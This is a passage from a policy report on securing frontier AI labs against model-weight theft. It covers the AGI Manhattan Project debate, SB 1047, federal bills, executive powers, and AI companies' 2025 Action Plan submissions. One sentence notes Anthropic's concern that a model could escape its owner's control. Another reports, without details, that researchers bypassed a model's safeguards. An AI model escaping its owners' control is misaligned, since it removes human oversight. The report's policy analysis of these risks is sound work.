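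Harris and Harris reply that the trust doesn't exist. No national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and they cite Russia's violations of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Chips that could verify that a country was keeping its promises might change this, but Harris and Harris thought such chips were years away. They wanted the project to fund them, and to improve intelligence on Chinese AI so that the United States could safely choose not to build superintelligence if nobody could control it.

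This is a stronger reply to those who hope for an agreement than to those who warn of a race. Aschenbrenner's better reply to the warning is that a country a year or two ahead can spend months on safety, while a country one or two months ahead can't. But that only helps if the lead is real, rivals don't attack to erase it, and the leader actually slows down. Katzke and Futerman have reason to doubt all three.

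Another worry is that talk of a project could help bring one about. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique that appeared soon afterwards, calls *Situational Awareness* "performative" because describing AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous race more likely. The Commission made its recommendation five months after the essay, which fits this account but doesn't prove it. Harris and Harris recall that lab researchers were already urging them to recommend nationalisation before their March 2024 report came out.

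### Power, talent and openness

A successful project would leave a few people in charge of an extraordinarily powerful technology. Aschenbrenner thinks private development would be worse, since it would give the same power to a chief executive. He argues that courts, elections and military discipline have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance arrangements at AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, since even the Vice President didn't know about the Manhattan Project.

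One of his footnotes undermines this. He says a lab chief could seize power without employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true inside a government project. He counts generals who refuse illegal orders among the safeguards of democracy, but that safeguard works only if people have to carry out the orders.

Harris and Harris worry that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They want approval from several people for major decisions, protection for whistleblowers, overseers who talk directly to researchers instead of relying on managers, and the ability to halt work after a serious breach. They model these safeguards on the nuclear chain of command, although an AI system accepts far more kinds of instruction than a missile does. They also admit that secrecy requires a small group, which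 makes abuse easier to hide.

With strict vetting, the project would also lose some of its best people. A senior researcher at a leading lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier researchers were foreign-born and that many were Chinese nationals. The brothers want to vet and hire foreign talent through a larger version of a scheme the national laboratories already use, with background checks faster than the normal clearance process. They would also let labs dismiss people based on those checks. Some researchers would fail the checks because of where their relatives live, and others might not want to hand over their phones.

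In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner responds to the complaint that security slows research. He argues that a single lab that accepts a 10% slowdown loses ground to its competitors, but if every American lab accepts it, the country keeps 90% of its progress, which is much better than having China steal everything. This is a good argument for common rules but a weaker one for a secure compound in the desert, because the 10% is only an illustration and researchers who leave would slow progress further. Aschenbrenner also assumes that China gets every advance immediately.

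His best argument for secrecy comes from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld his finding that graphite could work as a moderator in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had made a faulty measurement of graphite and had no published result to check it against. They turned to heavy water instead, which contributed to their programme's failure. AI research has also benefited from openness, though. Harris and Harris note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published techniques that made its training more than ten times as efficient, and that American labs could use them. They welcome this but advise American labs against publishing their own techniques.

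Aschenbrenner expected openly released models to survive if they lagged a couple of years behind the best. The AI Action Plan, by contrast, supported leading American open models.

### The predictions so far

Aschenbrenner attached dates to his political forecasts, so people can check them. By 21 May 2026, according to Dubach, the labs hadn't merged, Congress hadn't appropriated trillions, and the administration hadn't used the Defense Production Act (a law that lets the president direct private industry) for any such project. Export controls on chips had loosened.

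| Prediction from June 2024 | His date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | By mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Disputed; Harris and Harris already assumed in April 2025 that China had the labs' secrets |
| Washington asks if it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | Around 2026 or 2027 | The Commission proposed one in November 2024 |
| Labs merge into a national effort | By 2027 or 2028 | No merger by May |
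| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | By 2027 or 2028 | No such appropriation by May |
| Core researchers move to a secure site | Between late 2026 and 2028 | No project for them to join by May |

Dubach reasonably calls his political verdict provisional, since several deadlines run to the end of 2028. Still, his scorecard shows the technology advancing roughly on schedule while the government mostly didn't follow. That is awkward for Aschenbrenner, who thought advances in the technology would lead the government to act. He could reply that he expected officials to be late, as he compared them to the governments that ignored Covid until March 2020 and then shut everything down within weeks.

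He thought the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs might finally move Congress to act. In April and September 2026 the government publicly accused Chinese companies of copying American models, but the accusations concerned distillation, which doesn't require spies inside the labs. The government responded with a public warning and a plan to share intelligence with labs. Congress had a bill that would ask the NSA only to study what it would take to build advanced AI in secure government facilities. Meanwhile, a cross-industry group of about 40 people was trying to give private labs the option of reaching SL5 within three years, according to *Security*, a talk by one of its leaders.

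## The case for binding security requirements on private labs

Supporters of binding rules want private companies to keep building the most capable models, but under a legal duty to guard them well. Their case depends on the claim that labs, left to themselves, will spend too little on security. A person can accept that claim without sharing Aschenbrenner's view that AGI could arrive by 2027.

The usual argument for binding requirements is that the theft of a model also hurts people who aren't the lab's customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft would cost the lab $1 billion in lost business and everyone else $9 billion, mostly through cyberattacks, and that a $300 million security programme would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The programme would save the lab $100 million on average, so the lab won't buy it, even though it would save society as a whole $1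 billion and is therefore worth buying.

Aschenbrenner argued that competition discourages labs from improving security, because a lab that slows down to do so on its own falls behind. A binding rule would remove that disadvantage among the labs it covers. It wouldn't cover Chinese developers, but supporters can reply that an American lab may lose more ground from theft than from moving a little more slowly.

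How badly labs underinvest in security is hard to establish. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most labs at SL2 or SL3. Aschenbrenner complained in *Situational Awareness* that labs compared their security with that of "random tech startups". These are critics' judgements, and low spending isn't necessarily too low, since a lab already has its own reasons to protect a very valuable model. The argument that labs underinvest rests mainly on the harm to outsiders, so anyone who thinks that harm is small will think labs are spending about the right amount.

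Some people who accept the argument would only make labs disclose what they do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed limited transparency requirements in 2025. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) replied that transparency can't protect a lab from Chinese espionage or sabotage. The essayist, who has written extensively against excessive government secrecy, compared labs working towards advanced AGI with private nuclear facilities and bioweapons labs, and thought that catching spies once they were inside was too late. The comparison works well for the consequences of theft, because nobody can recall a stolen model, but less well for the rules, because a nuclear regulator knows which material is dangerous and an AI regulator would have to work out which models are.

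### Plans, reasonable care and set levels

Binding security requirements can take quite different forms. A law can require a lab to have a security plan and publish it. It can require reasonable precautions and leave a court to decide what was reasonable. Or it can require the lab to reach a specific level of protection, such as RAND's SL4.

Imagine that a lab has properly reached SL3 and a foreign intelligence service steals its best model anyway.

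| Duty | What the lab has to show | After the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Have a plan | That it published its protections and used them | The lab has probably kept the law |
| Take reasonable care | That its protections suited the risk | A court decides whether SL3 was good enough |
| Reach SL4 | That it passed an inspection at SL4 | The lab was breaking the law before the spies arrived |

A duty to plan is easy to enforce because an official only has to read the plan and check that the lab follows it. But a lab can comply with a weak plan if it describes the plan honestly and follows it. California's 2025 law mostly imposes this type of duty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. A duty to reach a specific level of security protects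 the most, but somebody has to define that level and test whether labs meet it.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was the most detailed security mandate to pass an American legislature. California's Assembly and Senate approved it in August 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the political arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

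California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered developers who fine-tuned such a model, meaning trained it further on new data, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. These thresholds were high for 2024, when even GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, would have fallen below the $100 million threshold.

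The main security duty required a developer, before training began, to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to be appropriate to the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded attacker, typically an intelligence service, that gets into an organisation and stays there. The bill's definition covered hacking, physical attacks and deception. A lab therefore had to plan its own defences against foreign spies as well as criminals.

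A lab that waited until a model was finished before securing it would leave partly trained copies exposed for months, and the last of those copies can be nearly as good as the finished model.

SB 1047 named no security level, so it belongs in the middle row of the table. It did add a duty to plan on top. Each developer had to do the following:

- Write a safety and security protocol in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it.
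- Put a senior person in charge of compliance.
- Review the protocol every year against the model's abilities and industry best practice.
- Publish a redacted copy, and show the full one to the state's Attorney General on request.

Redactions could protect public safety and trade secrets, which is sensible because a complete description of a lab's defences would be very useful to an attacker.

The bill also required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. An earlier version had delayed audits until 2028, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The auditor would see unredacted material, list any failures to comply and sign the report, and the developer would publish a redacted version. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have to sign a yearly statement of compliance that assessed the risk that following the protocol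 wouldn't be enough.

Under SB 1047, theft of a model's weights counted as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm". The bill defined critical harms as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage; similar damage from a model acting with little supervision; and other harms as grave. A theft that only helped a Chinese company catch up commercially might not have counted. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

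The Attorney General could bring a civil action against a developer that broke these rules. Employees could report violations to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and the bill barred their employers from retaliating. These provisions for employees might have helped with the flaws that a former OpenAI researcher described to Harris and Harris, since an auditor who visits once a year can easily miss flaws that staff regularly complain about.

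*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the clause on advanced persistent threats the "single biggest flaw" in the bill. The objection is a good one against the draft quoted there, which lacks the word "reasonable". RAND had just written that nobody could yet build defences fit for the strongest states, so a strict court might have concluded that no lab could lawfully train a covered model. With the word included, a lab could defend itself by showing that it did what a careful company could have done, but neither the lab nor the Attorney General would have known exactly what the law required until a judge ruled.

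The security clause also had gaps. It covered models and the copies under the developer's control, so it protected weights but not algorithmic insights. It also put the whole duty on the developer. The bill did regulate companies that run computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which is fast enough to train a covered model in under twelve days. But these companies only had to check on customers buying enough computing power to train such a model. A lab that rented its machines would have had to get physical security from its cloud company by contract. Alstott wanted Congress to impose the cybersecurity duty on the clusters' owners instead.

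### Bills in Congress

The federal bills of 2026 focused on disclosure, audits and incident reports. None of the three below had become law by the end of November.

De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as combining transparency mandates, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. An audit requirement can protect weights if the auditor has to examine how the lab stores them. Testing how a model could help a hacker is useful for other reasons, but it doesn't make the model harder to steal. De Mooy also mentions the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it received a report of a serious incident. That duty would fall on the department, not the labs, and would apply after the damage was done.

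The leading bill was the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that, under the bill, states could no longer create "new substantive obligations" about how developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. That list doesn't include protecting weights, so a state could perhaps still require labs to reach SL4, but it might not be able to send in an auditor to check.

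In November Trahan proposed changing the bill so that federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. Under her version a state could pass something like SB 1047 again, provided it was more protective than the federal law. That leaves open who decides what counts as more protective. If a state required stronger security but less disclosure than the federal law, it would be hard to say whether the state law was more protective overall.

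The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. They think it is unclear how Congress will respond and that states may move faster. Voters who dislike data centres don't necessarily want the government to make them more secure.

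### Requirements for labs, data centres and chip buyers

CNAS's *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025), published on inauguration day, asked the Trump administration for something between a mandate and a partnership. It argued that building data centres in America would be futile if adversaries could steal the models. China has a particular motive to steal them, because export controls limit its access to the chips it would need to train the best models itself.

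They wanted the NSA, CISA, NIST and the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, to help the companies develop, implement and verify stronger security protocols. Two months later, Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025), in *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, advised the White House to "uplift security requirements for AI labs and datacenters" by working with the private sector. They aimed to prevent interference with the technology as well as theft. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so these are its researchers' views.

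The word "requirements" suggests compulsion, while "working with the private sector" suggests persuasion. The January proposal is stronger than advice because the government would check whether a lab had done what it agreed to. But neither document sets a penalty for an American lab that refuses.

Under the Validated End User scheme, the Commerce Department approves foreign data centres to receive advanced American chips. CNAS suggested making specific security and oversight measures a condition of large exports, so that a data centre in Abu Dhabi, for example, would not get its chips if it refused them. This would give Washington real leverage, because buyers have few other sources of such chips. Oddly, Washington could then dictate security to an American company's partner in the Gulf but not to the same company's site in Texas.

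CNAS supported its case by citing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that breached major American telecoms companies. The campaign shows how hard it is to keep state hackers out. But telecoms is already heavily regulated, so the breach also shows that regulation alone doesn't secure an industry.

CNAS also made a tougher request in its January paper. It wanted the administration to make it a priority in its first hundred days to establish explicit government authority to keep a dangerous new model out of adversaries' hands if technical safeguards proved inadequate.

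### What a president could order alone

Tal Feldman, Kevin Xiao and Ibrahim Dagher (2026) addressed their proposals to the president instead of Congress. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published in the online journal Just Security on 30 November 2026, they argued that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies as a business decision. On the same day, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI repeated their calls for tighter guardrails on AI, according to Grande (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*.

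A president can act much faster than Congress but generally needs authority from a statute to impose duties on a private company. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) reviewed the laws that might provide that authority and estimated how likely a company was to defeat each use of them in court.

Federal purchasing is probably the strongest basis for binding security requirements. The 2021 executive order on software security, which Anthropic cited as a model in 2023, changed the requirements for federal suppliers without a new act of Congress. The government can use a purchasing rule to require a specific security level and an inspection. But a lab can avoid the rule by giving up the contract, which gets easier as its other revenue grows.

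Orders that a lab can't decline are harder to justify. In May 2026 Lawfare considered whether the president could force labs to submit their models for vetting under the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Communications Act of 1934, and quickly dismissed the last two. A Mercatus Center brief argues that the Defense Production Act doesn't extend that far either. Earlier presidents had used it for tangible problems of production and supply, and the brief calls important parts of President Biden's AI order, which relied on it, a significant overreach. Both discussions concern oversight of AI models. A security order would be somewhat different, because telling a defence supplier to guard its factory is closer to the Act's purpose than telling a software company to hand over its test results. Still, a lab that sells mostly to consumers and businesses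 could reasonably argue that the Act doesn't cover it.

Export law already gives the US government strong power over private labs. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, access to Fable 5 returned nineteen days later, after a privately negotiated agreement.

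This was a dispute about misuse, but it shows that the government can use export law to control who inside a lab has access to a model. Export law would be a very crude security measure because it restricts access by nationality, when the threat might be an American with debts. Since many frontier researchers are foreign-born, it could also bar much of a lab's workforce from working on its models.

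The Atlantic Council's proposal calls for the administration to use executive measures to create a clear public process quickly, but argues that only legislation will last, because the next president can easily undo executive measures. This is a particular problem for lab security because RAND estimated that SL5 would take about five years, longer than a presidential term, and a company may not start construction to meet a rule it expects to disappear.

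### Would the regulator know what to require?

Most of the people who best understand frontier labs work in them, and a government that pays much less will struggle to hire them. RAND's experts agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. An agency might therefore write a bad standard and force every lab to follow it, which would be worse than five labs each making a different mistake.

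Supporters can answer that the missing skill is mostly knowledge of how states attack, and that government has more of it than the labs do. Companies sometimes agree. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence and cybersecurity expertise among the things no private company can replicate. The NSA has more of this expertise than the Commerce Department, and California's government has almost none, which is a good reason to prefer a federal standard to a state one. California's SB 1047 avoided the problem by leaving the technical judgement to developers, auditors and courts. That works only if competent auditors exist, and anyone who can tell whether a lab would withstand the Chinese security services has probably worked for a security service.

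Binding requirements are more practical because there are so few frontier labs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five, and suggests that government assessors could be faster than a private auditing industry built from nothing. A regulator could understand five companies with a good team and no large bureaucracy. The same paper also shows how a mandate can fail. It examines a proposed federal framework under which CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, would test models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing, and a Congress that disliked it could weaken it by cutting the budget.

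### Would the standard be out of date?

A fixed list of security measures becomes outdated. A law based on Anthropic's 2023 advice would have required labs to control which employees could access the weights, but it would have done little about distillation, which doesn't require that access. Labs might also keep spending on the listed measures after attackers had changed their methods, because following the list would satisfy the regulator even when it didn't protect them from spies.

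A security standard is much easier to keep current if it specifies the attackers a lab must withstand rather than the defences it must use. A law could keep the aim of RAND's SL4 while an agency revised the list of defences. SB 1047 partly took this approach, since its duty depended on the model's risks and not on named products. The bill also required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year, with approval from a new Board of Frontier Models. This would have only partly addressed Newsom's worry about small models, because the $100 million cost threshold would have stayed in the statute, adjusted for inflation.

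Regular revision makes it harder for a company to know what it has to build. De Mooy, writing about the government's review of models before release, points to export controls on encryption and computing hardware. For decades officials published the technical thresholds that triggered the rules and kept their assessment methods classified. A security law could do the same. It could publish the test for which models need SL4, and use a secret, changing set of break-in attempts to check whether a lab has reached it. The lab would know which attackers it had to withstand, but not exactly how the testers would attack.

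Because the tests are classified, a lab that fails one may find it hard to dispute the result in public. Setting a deadline is also difficult, because a law that demanded SL5 immediately would amount to a ban on training, while one that allowed five years would leave today's models under weaker protection until then. Legislators could require SL3 soon and SL4 by a set date, and wait until somebody has built SL5 before setting a deadline for it.

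## What AI developers asked for

On 6 February 2025 the White House science office and the National Science Foundation invited the public to help shape the Trump administration's AI strategy. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official archive, holds 10,068 responses submitted before the 15 March deadline. Officials had announced that the strategy should not burden private companies unnecessarily, so a lab that would have welcomed tougher security rules had little to gain by asking for them.

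In their filings, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all asked for government help with security, but none asked for a law requiring labs to protect their model weights. They differed over how much help they needed and what they would give in return.

### Anthropic's eight requests

Anthropic (2025) filed on 6 March and discussed theft in the most detail. It expected that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks.

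Anthropic's main argument, like CNAS's, linked model theft to the export controls on advanced chips. The company concluded that the theft of even one frontier model could badly damage the whole system of controls.

It wanted the administration to do eight things about lab security:

- Open classified and unclassified channels through which labs and intelligence agencies can share information about threats.
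- Have labs and intelligence agencies, including those of close allies, monitor together what adversaries can do.
- Make foreign AI development a top priority for intelligence collection.
- Speed up security clearances for people in the industry.
- Direct NIST to write physical and cyber security standards for the computing clusters that train and run AI.
- Direct NIST to write technical standards for confidential computing.
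- Use federal purchasing rules to reward better security.
- Order a study of the advanced security requirements that highly agentic models, which act with little supervision, might eventually need.

Most of these requests would cost Anthropic very little. The exception is the purchasing rules, and Anthropic had already asked for something similar in 2023. The filing omits two-party control, Anthropic's main advice to other labs in 2023. The 2023 post also said that government might eventually compel labs to improve security. In 2025 Anthropic supported compulsion only for testing what models can do, and only if evidence emerged that AI systems posed critical national security risks.

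The study Anthropic proposed comes closest to a security mandate because it would examine requirements, though Anthropic didn't say who would impose them or when. Anthropic also wanted the study to cover control over the models, so part of the concern was that a model could escape its owner without being stolen.

### Export limits on weights

Anthropic also recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights" but didn't define which weights. Such restrictions can't stop spies, who would ignore them, but they can prevent a lab from keeping copies in countries where they are easier to steal.

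Anthropic warned that a shortage of electricity might drive American developers to countries with cheap energy, some of them authoritarian, where a government could take their model weights or use them as leverage. This was one of its arguments for building 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for AI in the United States by 2027.

Anthropic also wanted to stop exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's more advanced chips at the initial training of a model, but very good at generating text with a finished one. A ban would make stolen weights less useful in China, because someone who has stolen a finished model mostly needs chips to run it. Anthropic argued for the ban on other grounds, mainly that generating text is now part of how labs improve their models.

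### OpenAI's exchange

OpenAI's filing, signed by its vice president of global affairs (Lehane, 2025), came a week later. It centred on a partnership with AI companies that the Commerce Department would run, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Companies would join "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" and let the government learn about their models, including through testing on the secure premises of federal agencies.

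In return, the government would give the developers classified intelligence about threats such as Chinese economic espionage. It would protect the information they shared and make it easier for them to win government contracts. It would also give them liability protection, including preemption of state rules "that focus on frontier model security". OpenAI's example of such a rule was California's SB 1047.

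Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 six months earlier, so OpenAI was asking for protection against similar bills. It cited 781 AI-related state bills that year, though that count includes every kind of AI bill, not just those concerning frontier labs. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its filing that preemption would need an act of Congress.

Under the partnership OpenAI proposed, participating labs would receive warnings about Chinese hackers, and states could no longer make them improve their defences. For example, a lab at SL2 that joined would not have to meet a state requirement to reach SL3. OpenAI wanted the government to coordinate standards for safeguarding frontier models, but it didn't propose that participants should have to meet them.

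A promise of voluntary testing would give the government less than it might seem, because OpenAI and most other leading firms had already made one under President Biden (Fortune, 2025). Fortune also noted that OpenAI had been loudly calling for AI legislation a year or two earlier.

A lab may not want to show federal experts its weaknesses if a state attorney general could then use the same information against it in court. That justifies keeping what the lab discloses confidential, but not exempting the lab from state security law altogether.

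OpenAI was stricter about data centres abroad. It suggested that sites in countries with the freest access to American chips could have to avoid Chinese equipment and meet security requirements, including controls on model weights and personnel. These requirements, like those CNAS suggested for chip exports, would not apply to sites in the United States.

OpenAI was much less supportive than Anthropic of export limits on the weights themselves. It wrote that such controls, "if any", should balance protecting American technology against getting other countries to use American models.

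On government purchasing, Anthropic wanted rules that rewarded stronger security. OpenAI complained that FedRAMP, the approval scheme for cloud services, took 12 to 18 months when commercial checks took one to three, with no clear evidence that the extra time better protected government data. It suggested a faster route and a temporary waiver while agencies tried out AI tools. The faster route could still require a recent outside penetration test, with every problem fixed.

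OpenAI also wanted the government to speed up facility clearances so that labs could build custom models for national security agencies. These clearances allow a company to do classified work at a site and can take a year or longer to get. A lab with a cleared site has to follow government security rules there, which may be the most demanding security obligation OpenAI volunteered for.

### Google and the industry's joint filing

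Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), also dated 13 March, asked for more threat sharing with industry and for joint research on data centre security, chip security and confidential computing. Google wanted NIST to develop voluntary evaluations and guidelines for security protocols. Like OpenAI, it wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

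A Just Security roundup of the submissions grouped Google with CNAS and a Georgetown University research centre as wanting government and labs to work together against threats that include espionage. Google's own text refers more vaguely to "security threats to AI" and never mentions spies or stolen weights.

Google made a security argument against regulation, opposing compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. Such disclosures are risky, but SB 1047 had addressed much of the risk by allowing redactions. Anthropic, by contrast, had wanted the administration to encourage labs to share more about the practices they use to prevent theft.

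Google also proposed that a company's home government test the company's most capable models and that other governments accept the results. Google's stated reason was market access. The arrangement would also have a security benefit, since fewer governments would handle sensitive information about American models.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) asked for better ways to measure AI risks, testing facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, and more information sharing between agencies. It also supported voluntary testing before and after release. The Forum is an industry body whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It has a team working on how to secure frontier models, but its filing made no specific request about theft, probably because the members could agree about testing but not about model weights, since one of them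 was publishing its own.

### Openness as a kind of security

Meta didn't publicise its submission but gave a copy to Platformer, whose *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that most of it argued for open models. Meta warned that export controls on them "would take the U.S. out of that race" and allow Chinese companies such as DeepSeek to set the standard for the world. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, Meta also urged the government to use open models wherever possible, arguing that they were more secure.

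IBM (2025), which isn't one of the leading frontier developers, likewise presented openness as good for security in its 28 February filing. According to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), IBM wanted export controls on hardware but not on model weights.

Anthropic used "security" to mean protecting a model from theft, while Meta and IBM mostly meant that a model is safer to use if many people can inspect it and fix its flaws. A bank might trust a model more because outsiders have tested it, even though a criminal can download the same model without having to steal it.

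Meta replied to this in 2024, telling NTIA that closed models often only look secure, The Decoder reported. Meta argued that flaws in them can go unnoticed for a long time, and that if someone hacks one, only its developer knows enough to limit the damage. This is a fair criticism of relying on secrecy, but it doesn't help a company protect a model it hasn't released yet.

Microsoft hadn't published its submission when Fortune compared the filings on 17 March, but it had published a blog post by its president, Brad Smith, about President Biden's rule on chip exports. Microsoft wanted more countries in the rule's top tier. It also wanted the Commerce Department to have more resources to enforce a requirement that would have limited the best chips to data centres the US government certified as secure. Microsoft's aim, though, was to stop Chinese companies renting the chips through small providers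 in Asia and the Middle East that ask few questions.

| Company | Wanted from government | Accepted in return | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Intelligence sharing, faster staff clearances, NIST standards, purchasing incentives, export limits on certain weights | Security conditions on federal contracts; compulsory testing if evidence of critical risk appeared | A legal duty to protect weights |
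| OpenAI | Classified threat intelligence, liability protection, preemption, faster facility clearances | Voluntary testing by the government | A minimum level of security for participants |
| Google | Threat sharing, joint security research, preemption | Voluntary evaluations, mainly by the home government | Any mention of theft or espionage |
| Microsoft (blog post) | More countries with free access to chips, stronger enforcement | Government certification of data centres that receive the best chips | Security at labs in the United States |
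| Meta (as Platformer described it) | Freedom to publish weights, with no export controls on open models | Nothing | Protection of unreleased models |
| Frontier Model Forum | Measurement research, testing facilities, coordination between agencies | Voluntary testing before and after release | Any specific request about theft |

### Why the companies differed

The companies didn't link their requests to how they make money, so any account of their motives is inference, though some of it is fairly safe. Meta had little use for help preventing theft, since it gave its best-known models away, and it had good reason to fear a rule that treated publishing model weights as an export. It also wanted government business, and open weights suited that too. Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that American agencies and contractors could use Meta's Llama models for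 national security work.

Anthropic and OpenAI wanted clearances and classified briefings, while Google proposed joint research. This is probably because Anthropic and OpenAI are younger and less experienced in security, and because they sell access to models that nobody else has, so a competitor with a stolen copy could undercut them. Google builds its own data centres and earns most of its money elsewhere, so one stolen model would hurt it less.

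Microsoft runs one of the largest cloud businesses. *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025), testimony to a Senate committee in May, described the company's spending on data centres and a platform that also hosts other developers' models. Strict certification would cost Microsoft something, but it would cost the small providers Microsoft complained about much more.

Government contracts are a weaker explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wanted agencies to buy AI faster, and a company that hopes for defence work has reason to offer partnership and avoid a fight over regulation. EnvZone lists a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million for Google to develop prototype AI for national security. But the Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million of that, a trivial amount for Google.

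Business models also can't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed, since they sold nearly the same product to the same kinds of customers. OpenAI made preemption its first proposal, and Anthropic didn't ask for it. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls, while OpenAI wanted more countries to get chips freely. Their different views about how dangerous the technology is and what the new administration would listen to probably mattered more than revenue.

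### What the administration took up

The administration published its *AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The passage closest to lab security, "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", calls for the Defense and Homeland Security departments, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to work with leading developers to "enable the private sector to actively protect AI innovations from security risks", including hackers and insiders. This one-sentence passage takes the partnership position and sets no deadline, budget or required level of security.

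The administration was more specific about its own data centres. It wanted new technical standards for the high-security sites where military and intelligence agencies will run AI, and wanted those sites to be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This wording is close to RAND's definition of SL5. Labs could choose to meet such standards, but the Plan would not require them to do so for the clusters where they train their models.

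| Request | Who made it | What the Plan offered |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence for labs | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | A centre for sharing AI threat information, aimed at critical infrastructure in general |
| Intelligence on foreign AI projects | Anthropic | Yes, as a priority for several agencies |
| Security standards for AI clusters | Anthropic | Standards for data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies |
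| Faster clearances | Anthropic for staff, OpenAI for facilities | Nothing |
| Work on confidential computing | Anthropic, Google | Nothing |
| Purchasing rules that reward security | Anthropic | Nothing; a purchasing rule against ideological bias instead |
| Export limits on certain weights | Anthropic | Nothing; support for open models instead |
| Preemption of state laws | OpenAI, Google, IBM | Less federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules |
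| Freedom to publish weights | Meta, IBM | Yes |

The administration used federal contracts to discourage labs from building politically biased models. Anthropic's idea also depended on federal contracts, and an agency that can refuse to buy a biased model could also refuse to buy from a lab with poor security. The obstacle to Anthropic's idea was therefore not a principled objection to attaching conditions to contracts.

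The companies that opposed new burdens did best. Meta got what it wanted on open models. OpenAI and Google didn't get preemption, which the president couldn't have granted alone, but the administration discouraged strict state laws. Anthropic got the intelligence priority and part of what it wanted on standards.

On the day the Plan came out, Anthropic welcomed its "safety testing and security coordination" and wrote that many of the recommendations reflected Anthropic's own submission. Anthropic praised the Plan's commitment to CAISI and its support for research into how AI systems work, but wanted the administration to go further and require labs to report publicly on how they test their models and manage catastrophic risks, ideally under one national standard. It opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as "too blunt an instrument" and objected strongly to the administration's recent decision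 to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again.

Anthropic had asked for more help against theft than any other lab, but that day it didn't publicly mention the missing clearances, purchasing incentives or weight controls. It may have thought that complaining would achieve little, or it may have cared more about chips and transparency.

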